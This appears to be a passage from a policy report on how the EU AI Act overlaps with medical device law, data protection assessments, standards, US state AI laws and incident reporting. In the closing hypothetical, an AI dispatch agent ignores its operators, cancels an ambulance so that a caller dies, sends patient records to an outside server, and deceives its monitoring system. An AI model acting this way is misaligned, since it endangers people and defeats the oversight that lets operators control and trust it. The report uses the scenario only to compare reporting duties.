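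### Medical devices, step by step

Much work remains where both laws apply in full, as they do for medical devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the AI Board, which represents the member states on the AI Act, endorsed joint guidance on the overlap in June 2025. It is not legally binding and does not express the Commission's official position.

Device law sorts products by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. AI in a device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body must assess the device. This applies to all devices in class IIa or higher but only a few in class I. Software for finding tumours in scans would normally be in class IIa or higher. The AI Act does not raise its device class.

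The manufacturer has to match the two laws' terms. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer is the "provider" and the hospital is the "deployer". Under device law, the "user" is the radiologist or other person who operates the device, so the instructions have to serve both the hospital and its staff.

The manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and one quality system for both laws. The table shows what it would add.

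| Subject | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Reducing risks to health and safety throughout the device's life | Risks to fundamental rights, and risks from biased data |
| Data (Article 10) | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended patients | Rules for the training, validation and testing data, including a search for bias |
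| Documentation (Article 11) | Software design, data processing and risk management | Data governance, key design choices and the computing resources used in training |
| Logs (Article 12) | A unique identifier that traces the device through the supply chain | Automatic records of what the system does in use |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that is safe for its intended users | Documented ways for people to oversee the system and intervene |
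| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Surveillance of the device's safety and performance | Interaction with other AI systems, where relevant |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Reports of serious harm to health | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

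The Act's data requirements create the most new work. A clinical study can show that the tumour software works well on a representative sample of patients, but the Act also regulates the scans used to train the model. The manufacturer has to know where the scans came from, how people labelled them and which patients they under-represent. A manufacturer that bought a model trained by another company may not have this information.

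Most device manufacturers already run a quality system under ISO 13485. Kiwa's *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6*, a certification company's summary of the guidance, advises them to update it for the AI Act. ISO 13485 has no requirements specific to AI, but its existing clauses give the additions a natural place:

- Under design and development (clause 7.3), the manufacturer would plan its datasets and set the accuracy that the software must reach for each group of patients before testing begins.
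- Under purchasing (clause 7.4), it would check the suppliers of labelled scans and pre-trained models.
- Under feedback and reporting (clause 8.2), it would analyse information from hospitals' logs and add breaches of fundamental rights to the events that it reports.

ISO 13485 has an older clause order than ISO/IEC 42001, so a manufacturer that uses both cannot match their clauses by number. The European edition of ISO 13485 gives a presumption of conformity with medical device law but not with the AI Act, for which EN 18286 is the relevant quality standard.

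MDCG accepts that human oversight measures such as a stop button can reduce risk, but warns against letting a person interrupt a highly autonomous surgical system at a critical moment if this would endanger the patient. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a manufacturer could let the surgeon take over only when it is safe.

Software updates are simpler if the manufacturer plans them in advance. Suppose it intends to retrain the tumour software every year on new scans. The updates do not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act if its documentation describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and the notified body reviews the plan in the original assessment. MDCG considers that they do not count as a change to the certified device under device law either. Retraining outside the plan could require a new assessment.

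The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, so the start date it gives for devices and its advice on later units of an existing model are outdated.

### The dispute over sector exceptions

The main argument for the 2026 changes is that companies should not have to do the same work twice. The legislators wrote that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps", and that late standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They gave no figure for the duplicated work.

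Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. The Council of the EU (2026) said in a negotiating note that the proposal had no support among the member states, and called it a "radical change in the regulatory architecture" of the Act. The note named medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery among the sectors affected. The final text looks like a compromise that moves machinery to Section B and applies Article 2(13) to the other sectors instead.

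Redacción Médica's *La industria europea pide una vía regulatoria única para la IA sanitaria* (2026) reported in October that health industry organisations still wanted the AI requirements written into device law, to avoid duplication and speed up access to new products. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reported that speakers at a conference of regulatory specialists similarly called for a more streamlined framework.

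MDCG's guidance contains the best argument against simply exempting medical devices from the Act. Device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so an exemption without new device rules would leave patients with less protection. The industry's proposal partly addresses this problem because it would keep the requirements but move them to a different law. The machinery example suggests that the duties of organisations that use the products could still be lost, because in that case they did not move with the other requirements.

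The legislators' reasoning is not entirely consistent. They state that the Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", yet they cite possible overlaps to justify the move of machinery. They refer to the specific nature of the machinery sector but do not explain how it differs from lifts or toys. The late standards are a weak reason for moving a sector, because postponing the high-risk rules already gave companies more time.

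Exceptions in sector law can also leave people unevenly protected. A hospital that buys tumour software gets a product that meets the Act's high-risk requirements. If it builds the same software for its own patients under device law's exemption, no notified body is involved and the software is generally not high-risk under the Act. The exemption helps hospitals treat patients for whom no suitable commercial device exists, but those patients face the same risk of a missed tumour. MDCG acknowledged the risks of such in-house devices and promised further guidance.

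### What remains undecided

Companies will not know how much the 2026 changes save them until the Commission has adopted the detailed rules.

| Due | Document | What it should settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) | How manufacturers can combine documents, risk management and quality systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts under Article 2(13) | Which duties the Commission will limit, and for which products |
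| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans | What a plan for monitoring after sale should contain |
| In application by 2 August 2028 | Delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation | The AI requirements for machines |
| No date | Joint standards under Article 40(2) | Whether one set of procedures can satisfy both laws |

The European Commission has also planned guidelines on how the AI Act fits with the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation.

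A manufacturer of medical software can start work now on the AI Act's requirements for bias and fundamental rights, because the Commission is unlikely to find that medical device law already covers them. The manufacturer has more reason to wait before creating new procedures for instructions or document storage, because device law is closer to the Act in those areas.

For some medical devices, it is unclear when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device and is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the amended Article 43, its manufacturer follows the device assessment, but the Act does not expressly state whether the high-risk rules apply from December 2027, the date for listed uses, or from August 2028, the date for products. MDCG considers that the product route should prevail when both apply, which points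 to the later date. Its view is not binding, so preparing for December 2027 is safer.

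## Can one assessment cover both organisational risk and people's rights?

One set of documents can cover both organisational risk and people's rights. An organisation can describe an AI system once and use that description in every assessment, but it has to judge the risk to its own objectives separately from the risk to people, because a gain for the organisation does not cancel a harm to a person.

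Four assessments cover risks to people. The GDPR requires the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and the AI Act will require the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from 2 December 2027. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems. HUDERIA is an assessment method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

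| | Who must do it | When | Whose interests count | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, if a high risk is likely | Before it starts using the data | The people the data describe | Management; the data protection authority if it asks or if a high risk remains |
| FRIA | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Before first use of a high-risk system | People and groups the system is likely to affect | The market surveillance authority |
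| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, though ISO/IEC 42001 requires some form of impact assessment | The organisation decides | Individuals, groups and society | Managers, and an auditor if the organisation seeks certification |
| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a country makes it compulsory | From planning onwards, with repeated reviews | People's human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No fixed recipient |

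### What each assessment contains

A DPIA must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. Organisations can choose their own format, but the national data protection authorities have drafted a common form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). The template lists nine warning signs of high risk. A bank's scoring tool shows at least four of them because it scores people, feeds into decisions with serious effects, works on a large scale and can keep people from getting a contract.

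The form has two rounds of risk analysis. The first covers harm that occurs even when the tool works as designed, and the second covers accidents, errors and attacks. If the tool refuses people with short credit histories, as its designers intended, that harm belongs in the first round, while a leak of payslips belongs in the second. A bank that copied its answers from a register of security incidents would leave the first round empty.

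The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026) calls the draft too complex and duplicative, and says it exceeds the GDPR's requirements in several respects. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) defends some of the repetition as a deliberate way to make each mandatory element explicit and traceable.

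Article 27 of the AI Act lists the six parts of a FRIA. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The list does not mention necessity or proportionality, the tests courts usually use to decide whether an interference with a right is lawful. A DPIA does include them, so a FRIA does not cover everything a DPIA does.

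The FRIA duty also covers fewer cases than its name suggests. A private employer that screens applicants with high-risk AI needs a DPIA but usually no FRIA, unless it provides public services. A public hospital that uses AI to find tumours does not need a FRIA if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A deployer that does need a FRIA may, in similar cases, rely on an earlier one or on an assessment by the provider. However, a software company can describe its model's error rates, but it does not know what a particular bank does with an applicant after a low score.

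ISO/IEC 42005 covers both how to manage an assessment and what it should contain. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* maps the clause headings of the draft standard to the AI RMF. Some of these headings concern timing, responsibilities, approval and review. Others concern intended and unintended uses, data, the model, interested parties, benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. The crosswalk leaves eight of its 19 rows empty, including all four under Manage, the AI RMF function for acting on risks. The empty rows may reflect the mappers' choices, but a bank should still check that its assessment ends in concrete measures, because a FRIA requires them.

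HUDERIA is an assessment of an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance, to support a treaty that obliges its parties to manage AI risks. The assessor first examines the system's purpose and setting to decide how much scrutiny it needs, then consults the people affected, assesses the impact and writes a mitigation plan. The impact assessment covers how serious an effect would be, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. Effects on democracy matter little for credit scoring but a great deal for a system that ranks political news.

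### Rating each right separately

An organisation can combine commercial risks into a single sum because it may accept one loss in exchange for a larger gain. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects that does not allow this for rights. Mantelero wrote it for the European Commission's research department as advice, not official guidance. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

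Suppose the scoring tool poses a low risk to privacy and to freedom of expression but a very high risk of discrimination. An average would make the tool look acceptable, but with separate ratings the bank can see which problem it has to solve.

ISO/IEC 42001 connects the two kinds of risk in one direction, by requiring an organisation to consider the results of its impact assessment when it assesses its own risks. A discriminatory tool can harm the organisation too, through fines and lost customers.

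### Reusing a DPIA under the amended Article 27(4)

Under the original Article 27(4), where a DPIA already met one of the FRIA duties, the FRIA was meant to "complement" it, but the article did not explain how. The 2026 amendment instead lets the bank refer to the DPIA or copy from it in the FRIA, provided the DPIA meets the duty in question. The bank no longer has to write the same text twice, but the FRIA must still cover all six parts.

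The table applies this to a bank that has a DPIA for its scoring tool. Neither law lists these matches, so they are a matter of judgement.

| Part of the FRIA | What the bank can reuse | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Process in which it uses the system | The DPIA's purposes and data flows; intended use from an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment | The steps between the score and the final decision |
| Period and frequency | Dates and frequency from the DPIA | Little |
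| People and groups affected | The DPIA's categories of people; interested parties under ISO/IEC 42005 or HUDERIA | People whose data it does not hold, such as an applicant's children |
| Risks of harm | The DPIA's first round of risk analysis; harms found under ISO/IEC 42005 or HUDERIA | Rights that the earlier work left out, and the provider's information on the tool's limits |
| Human oversight | Safeguards for automated decisions | Who can overrule a score, in line with the provider's instructions |
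| Measures if harm occurs | The DPIA's action plan | Internal responsibilities and a complaints procedure |
| Notification | Nothing | The completed official template |

The DPIA's analysis of legal basis, retention periods and data transfers does not belong in a FRIA, so a FRIA cannot replace a DPIA. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan site for data protection officers, starts with a shared description of the project and then separates the two assessments. About 40 of its 64 pages are for the DPIA and five are for the FRIA, though the FRIA may take longer to complete because it needs a judgement on each right.

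Deployers can also use the provider's instructions for both assessments. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 26(9) requires deployers to use them, where applicable, in their DPIA, and Article 27 requires deployers to use them when analysing harm in the FRIA.

The bank must send its FRIA to a market surveillance authority, normally its financial supervisor, which may never have seen the DPIA. The supervisor could not follow a cross-reference to "section 3.1" unless the bank attached that section. The bank could copy the text into the FRIA instead, but it would then have two versions to update.

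The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. The AI Office wrote the draft with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the six parts of Article 27. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The amended Act requires the template to allow cross-references to the DPIA where relevant.

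ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed the FRIA but asked for meaningful public consultation while the Commission developed the template. The Commission has since opened the draft to comment, and the value of this consultation depends on how much of the draft it is still willing to change. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, lists the relation between the two assessments as a topic of the joint guidelines that the Commission and the EDPB are preparing.

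### Can a technical standard protect fundamental rights?

The template standardises the questions and leaves the answers to each deployer. A harmonised standard has more legal force because it carries a presumption of conformity. Researchers and consumer groups disagree with the EU's use of such standards to support a law on fundamental rights.

Gornet and Maxwell argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that no standard can certify respect for rights, because a violation depends on context and only a court can establish it. A fire-safety standard can set the temperature a door must withstand, but a similar limit for fairness would define an acceptable amount of discrimination, and companies could stop improving once they reached it.

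Even the choice of a measure involves a decision about values. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of facial recognition, where some fairness measures use the average error across groups. Suppose one system fails for 1 per cent of people in three groups and 9 per cent in a fourth, while another fails for 3 per cent in all four. Both average 3 per cent, but the first serves one group much worse than the others. A measure that compares the best and worst groups would reveal the difference, but small changes in the test can alter its result considerably. A committee choosing between these measures would have to decide which problem matters more.

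Their second objection concerns who makes these decisions. The EU's regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment but not fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC are private associations in which industry has most of the influence, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. About a third of CEN's publications and 73 per cent of CENELEC's came from ISO and IEC, where ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has no formal right to take part. ANEC has advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights.

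The argument for standards is about procedures. A standard can set out how to run a risk management system or a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which skills an ethics officer needs, and which fairness measures exist and how to calculate them. It can also require companies to disclose their results in a comparable form. Gornet and Maxwell accept all of this, but they object to standards that choose the fairness measure, set the threshold or decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

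The disagreement is therefore about whether a harmonised standard can remain procedural. Gornet and Maxwell expect that such standards will always be written to set thresholds, because they are needed to show compliance. EN 18286 does not fit this prediction, but few people would have expected a fairness threshold in a quality management standard. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, will be a better test.

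Procedural standards still affect people's rights. Suppose the bias standard tells a provider to choose a measure, justify it and record the results, and the provider chooses one that hides its tool's poor performance for one group. Because the provider followed the standard, it would be presumed to comply with Article 10, and an authority would have to prove otherwise. The damage is limited because the presumption covers only the AI Act, so an applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

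### The people who write the standards

For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed experts serving on JTC 21, the European committee drafting the standards. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society members struggled to find the time and money to take part, and many were frustrated. The AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver on time.

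Gornet concludes that the standards bodies avoided difficult value judgements by keeping their texts general, and that the main trustworthiness standard might largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. This weakens the case for procedural standards, because a procedure that only restates the law gives a provider little help. She wrote before the committee had finished its main standards, so her prediction may prove wrong for some of them. She proposes standards for particular uses, where a committee can be specific. A standard for credit scoring could, for instance, name the groups to test, but this would also bring the committee closer to the value judgements that she and Maxwell want to leave to regulators and courts.

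CEN and CENELEC have made some room for rights in their work. JTC 21's working group on the social aspects of AI took up subjects the Commission had not requested, such as manipulative design. That work and the fundamental rights annex in draft EN 18286 do more to address the committee's lack of expertise than its lack of a mandate. Public access to standards is also contested. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards because of an overriding public interest. CEN and CENELEC responded that their copyright was not in question.

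### When the Commission can step in

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications in place of standards under certain conditions. One ground is that the relevant harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Under the 2024 text, the Commission can do this only if it has not cited a standard for the same requirement and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. If the bias standard turned out to be weak on rights, the Commission would therefore have to refuse to cite it before writing specifications instead.

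Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity. They bind providers more strictly than standards do, because a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

This power partly answers the objection about mandate, since the Commission is accountable to Parliament, unlike the standards bodies. But it does not answer the objection about context, because Commission officials would face the same choice between fairness measures as a committee of engineers. Common specifications also could not replace the FRIA, because Article 41 covers the requirements for the AI system, while the FRIA covers what a particular bank does with it.

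## What happens when jurisdictions set different rules for the same AI system?

A company that offers one AI system in several jurisdictions has to meet the rules of each, except where a law accepts work the company has already done for another purpose. The EU can connect its own laws, as it did when it let a bank reuse its DPIA in a FRIA, but it can't do the same for the laws of Colorado or California. In the United States, the states have written most of the AI-specific law, and the federal government is trying to stop some of it.

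### How a law can use an outside standard

A legislature can refer to a voluntary standard or another law instead of writing every rule itself. Colorado's 2024 AI act did this in three ways, each of which benefits companies differently.

| Use of outside work | Benefit to a company | Example in Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | It may escape liability for a violation | Following the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, after finding and fixing the violation |
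| Evidence of reasonable care | It can more easily show that it took the care the law requires | Running a risk programme that is reasonable in light of either document |
| Accepted equivalent | It does not have to repeat the work | Reusing an impact assessment written for another law |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or results arising from the use of AI. A deployer of a high-risk system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system every year and explain decisions that went against people. If it met all these duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

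The defence was more demanding. Suppose a bank's internal review found that its scoring tool wrongly refused many applicants from one ethnic group. The bank had to correct the problem and prove that it otherwise complied with both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. In place of those two, it could rely on another recognised framework that was about as strict as the act itself, or on one that the attorney general had designated. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have covered the AI RMF. Nobody certifies compliance with the AI RMF, so it is unclear what the bank would have had to prove for that part.

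Colorado's act referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so NIST, a federal agency, could change the conditions of a defence under the act without a vote in Colorado. NIST's current revision, which is to drop references to diversity, equity and inclusion, would have applied automatically to the act, a law against discrimination.

The defence worked only against the attorney general. It gave the bank no protection from an applicant who sued under anti-discrimination law.

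### What replaced it

Colorado postponed the 2024 act from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From 1 January 2027 it will instead give people information and a way to challenge decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing. A bank that uses a scoring tool must tell applicants about it in advance and, within 30 days of refusing someone, explain the tool's role. The applicant can ask the bank to correct inaccurate data and have a person review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

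The new act does not mention the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's AI law no longer requires companies to run a risk programme, so there is no programme to measure against them. Instead of the defence, companies get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. This applies until 2030, and only if a fix is possible and the company did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for the Colorado defence will never be able to use it for that purpose.

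The new act still accepts some work done under other laws. A lender can use the refusal letter that federal credit law requires, but only if the letter also contains everything Colorado requires. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business, and most of the act does not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Banks lost the broader exemption they had in the 2024 act, which treated them as fully compliant if a banking regulator examined them under rules about as strict or stricter.

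Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that Colorado's 2024 act "will not take effect", but the replacement act does not repeal it until 1 January 2027. Read literally, the old duties applied from 30 June 2026 until then. The practical effect was small because only the attorney general could enforce them, and *Colorado's AI Landscape* (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026) reports that he had said he would not do so that summer.

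### The Texas alternative

Texas still offers a defence linked to a NIST framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove intent. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, outside feedback or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

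The Texas act refers to the generative AI profile, which suits a chatbot better than a credit-scoring model, so a lender may prefer to rely on the main AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as its recognised framework. The act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, so a court would have to decide whether it qualifies.

The differences matter most when a company discriminates unintentionally. For example, the scoring tool might refuse creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as those from other groups.

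| Law | Position of the company |
|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | In breach if it had not taken reasonable care to prevent this |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Not in breach if it gave the required notices and reviews, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Texas | Not in breach on this evidence alone |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider must look for the bias and take measures to correct it |

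One bias test could produce evidence for all four, but a test designed only for Texas might look for signs of intent and miss the unequal results that EU law requires a provider to examine.

### The federal government against the states

The federal government opposes state rules that hold companies responsible for unintended discrimination by AI. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14365 set out a process to discourage, challenge and potentially override state AI laws.

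The first test was a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records that the company sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, making six constitutional claims, including that the law violated free speech and due process. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also argued that key provisions were vague and that the law burdened trade between states.

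The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, relying only on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that a company required to prevent unintended differences between groups would have to treat people differently by race or sex. It also objected that the act banned some discrimination and permitted the rest, because it did not count AI as discriminatory when companies used it "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", a phrase quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

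Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports one opposing argument, from the privacy organisation EPIC, that neither the president nor an agency can remove state AI laws. This argument is strong against the executive order alone, because only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can override a valid state law. It does not apply to a constitutional lawsuit, because a court can strike down a state law without any act of Congress.

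Civil rights advocates also defend the rules themselves. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reports their concern that federal policy could prevent states from regulating discriminatory AI. Legal history partly supports them. The Supreme Court recognised employment claims based on unequal results in 1971, and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991. If a duty to avoid such results inherently violated equal protection, parts of federal law would be in doubt too. But the Supreme Court has never fully settled how these claims fit with equal protection, and Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that it would eventually have to.

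Whether the rules conflict depends largely on how a company reduces the difference between groups. It could lower the pass mark for one group, which is the kind of treatment the Justice Department objects to. It could instead remove a misleading variable or collect better data, which makes the tool more accurate for everyone. Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care but did not prescribe either method.

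The equal protection clause binds governments, not private companies, so a company would not have violated it by following Colorado's act. The lawsuit therefore concerns whether the state's rule is valid, not whether a company can obey two rules at once. Federal employment and credit laws do bind companies, and they forbid decisions based on race. A company operating nationwide can reduce its risk by testing results for each group and correcting the cause of an error, without setting different pass marks for different groups.

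The case stopped before the court ruled on these arguments. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 act, and Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that the judge approved the pause, let the Justice Department join and suspended the deadlines. Jenner & Block says that xAI is to request an injunction after the state finishes its rulemaking. The rules are due by 1 January 2027, so the case could resume soon, although the duty at its centre will no longer exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the challenge could still delay the new act.

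The political dispute continued after the duty was repealed. A federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's repealed law, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A bipartisan draft bill from two House members would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the targets as state laws on "the development of AI models". On that wording, the bill would threaten state rules for model developers more than Colorado's new act, which mostly concerns how companies use AI in decisions. State laws remain binding unless Congress or a court overrides them.

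### Four sets of rules for the most capable models

Companies that develop the most capable models face a separate set of overlapping rules, mainly about catastrophic accidents and misuse. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models helps developers meet binding duties in the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are state laws. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

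| | Legal status | Main commitments | Does it accept compliance with other rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, security and incident reports | No foreign rules; developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways |
| SB 53 | State law since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | Federal incident-reporting rules, if California designates them as equivalent |
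| RAISE Act | State law from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Uses California's definition of an incident, but this alone does not make a California report count in New York |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, control standards and board reviews | Cannot excuse a company from any law |

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do not cover the same models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, while SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but fall outside SB 53.

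The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must have an outside auditor and an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, but that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews and for minimum control standards, which are due by 31 January 2027.

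The order of these deadlines is awkward, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to agree on the minimum standards. Until they agree, an auditor could use the company's own safety policies or an existing framework, so two auditors might check quite different things. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for the auditors as well. It is an opinion piece by an auditor with a commercial interest in a well-regulated audit market, but the concern is reasonable.

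California's arrangement comes closest to recognising another government's rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are about as strict as California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. Developers cannot choose an equivalent themselves. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its safety framework.

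Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that New York's original RAISE Act tied incidents to very large harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident", so a company can use one internal test for both states, though it must still follow two sets of deadlines.

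### One incident under six sets of rules

Suppose it is January 2028 and the laws described here apply in their present form. An ambulance service in an EU country uses an AI agent to rank emergency calls and dispatch vehicles, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. A Californian company built both the agent and its underlying model and has signed the EU code of practice.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 3 January, the service and the company learn that the agent ignored its operators overnight. It cancelled an ambulance, and the caller died. It also sent patients' records to an outside server.

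The table lists six sets of rules that could require a report. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What makes the incident reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The ambulance service, if covered, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team | A significant incident affecting its services | Early warning within 24 hours (4 January); fuller notice within 72 hours (6 January); final report a month later |
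| GDPR | The ambulance service, to the data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours (6 January) |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The company, to the market surveillance authority | A death linked to a high-risk system | 10 days (13 January); 2 days (5 January) if there was serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | The company, to the AI Office | A death linked to a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 10 days (13 January); also 2 days for such disruption |
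| SB 53 | The company, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days (18 January); 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The company, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours after it determines that an incident occurred (6 January at the earliest) |

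The earliest deadlines are likely to fall long before anyone knows why the agent failed, but the first reports can be incomplete and the company can add its findings later. The company also has to decide quickly whether the agent could fail the same way elsewhere, because a continuing danger would shorten California's deadline from 15 days to 24 hours.

Each deadline depends on when somebody notices the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, so the company might learn about the death from the ambulance service. The AI Act requires deployers to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, but the two organisations still need a contact who is available at night.

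Article 73(9) of the AI Act can remove some duplicate reporting within the EU. If the provider of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This company would qualify only if it had such duties itself, so the ambulance service's reporting under NIS2 would not be enough.

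### What a single EU entry point would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, as part of a wider package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies would use one interface to report incidents under several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks and other financial firms (Society for Computers and Law, *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, 2025). The proposal would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for those likely to create a high risk.

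The ambulance service could submit its NIS2 and GDPR reports through one interface, which would reduce the six separate submissions in the example to five. The company would gain little, because the proposed list of laws does not include Article 73 of the AI Act and the EU cannot receive reports on behalf of California or New York. A bank would benefit more if a cyberattack exposed customers' data, since it may have to report the same attack under both DORA and the GDPR.

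A shared interface would also leave jurisdictions with different definitions of an incident. Suppose nobody had died and no records had left the service, but the company found that the agent had deceived its monitoring system outside a test. California and New York would require a report if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but Article 73 would not, because its definition covers only harm that has already occurred.

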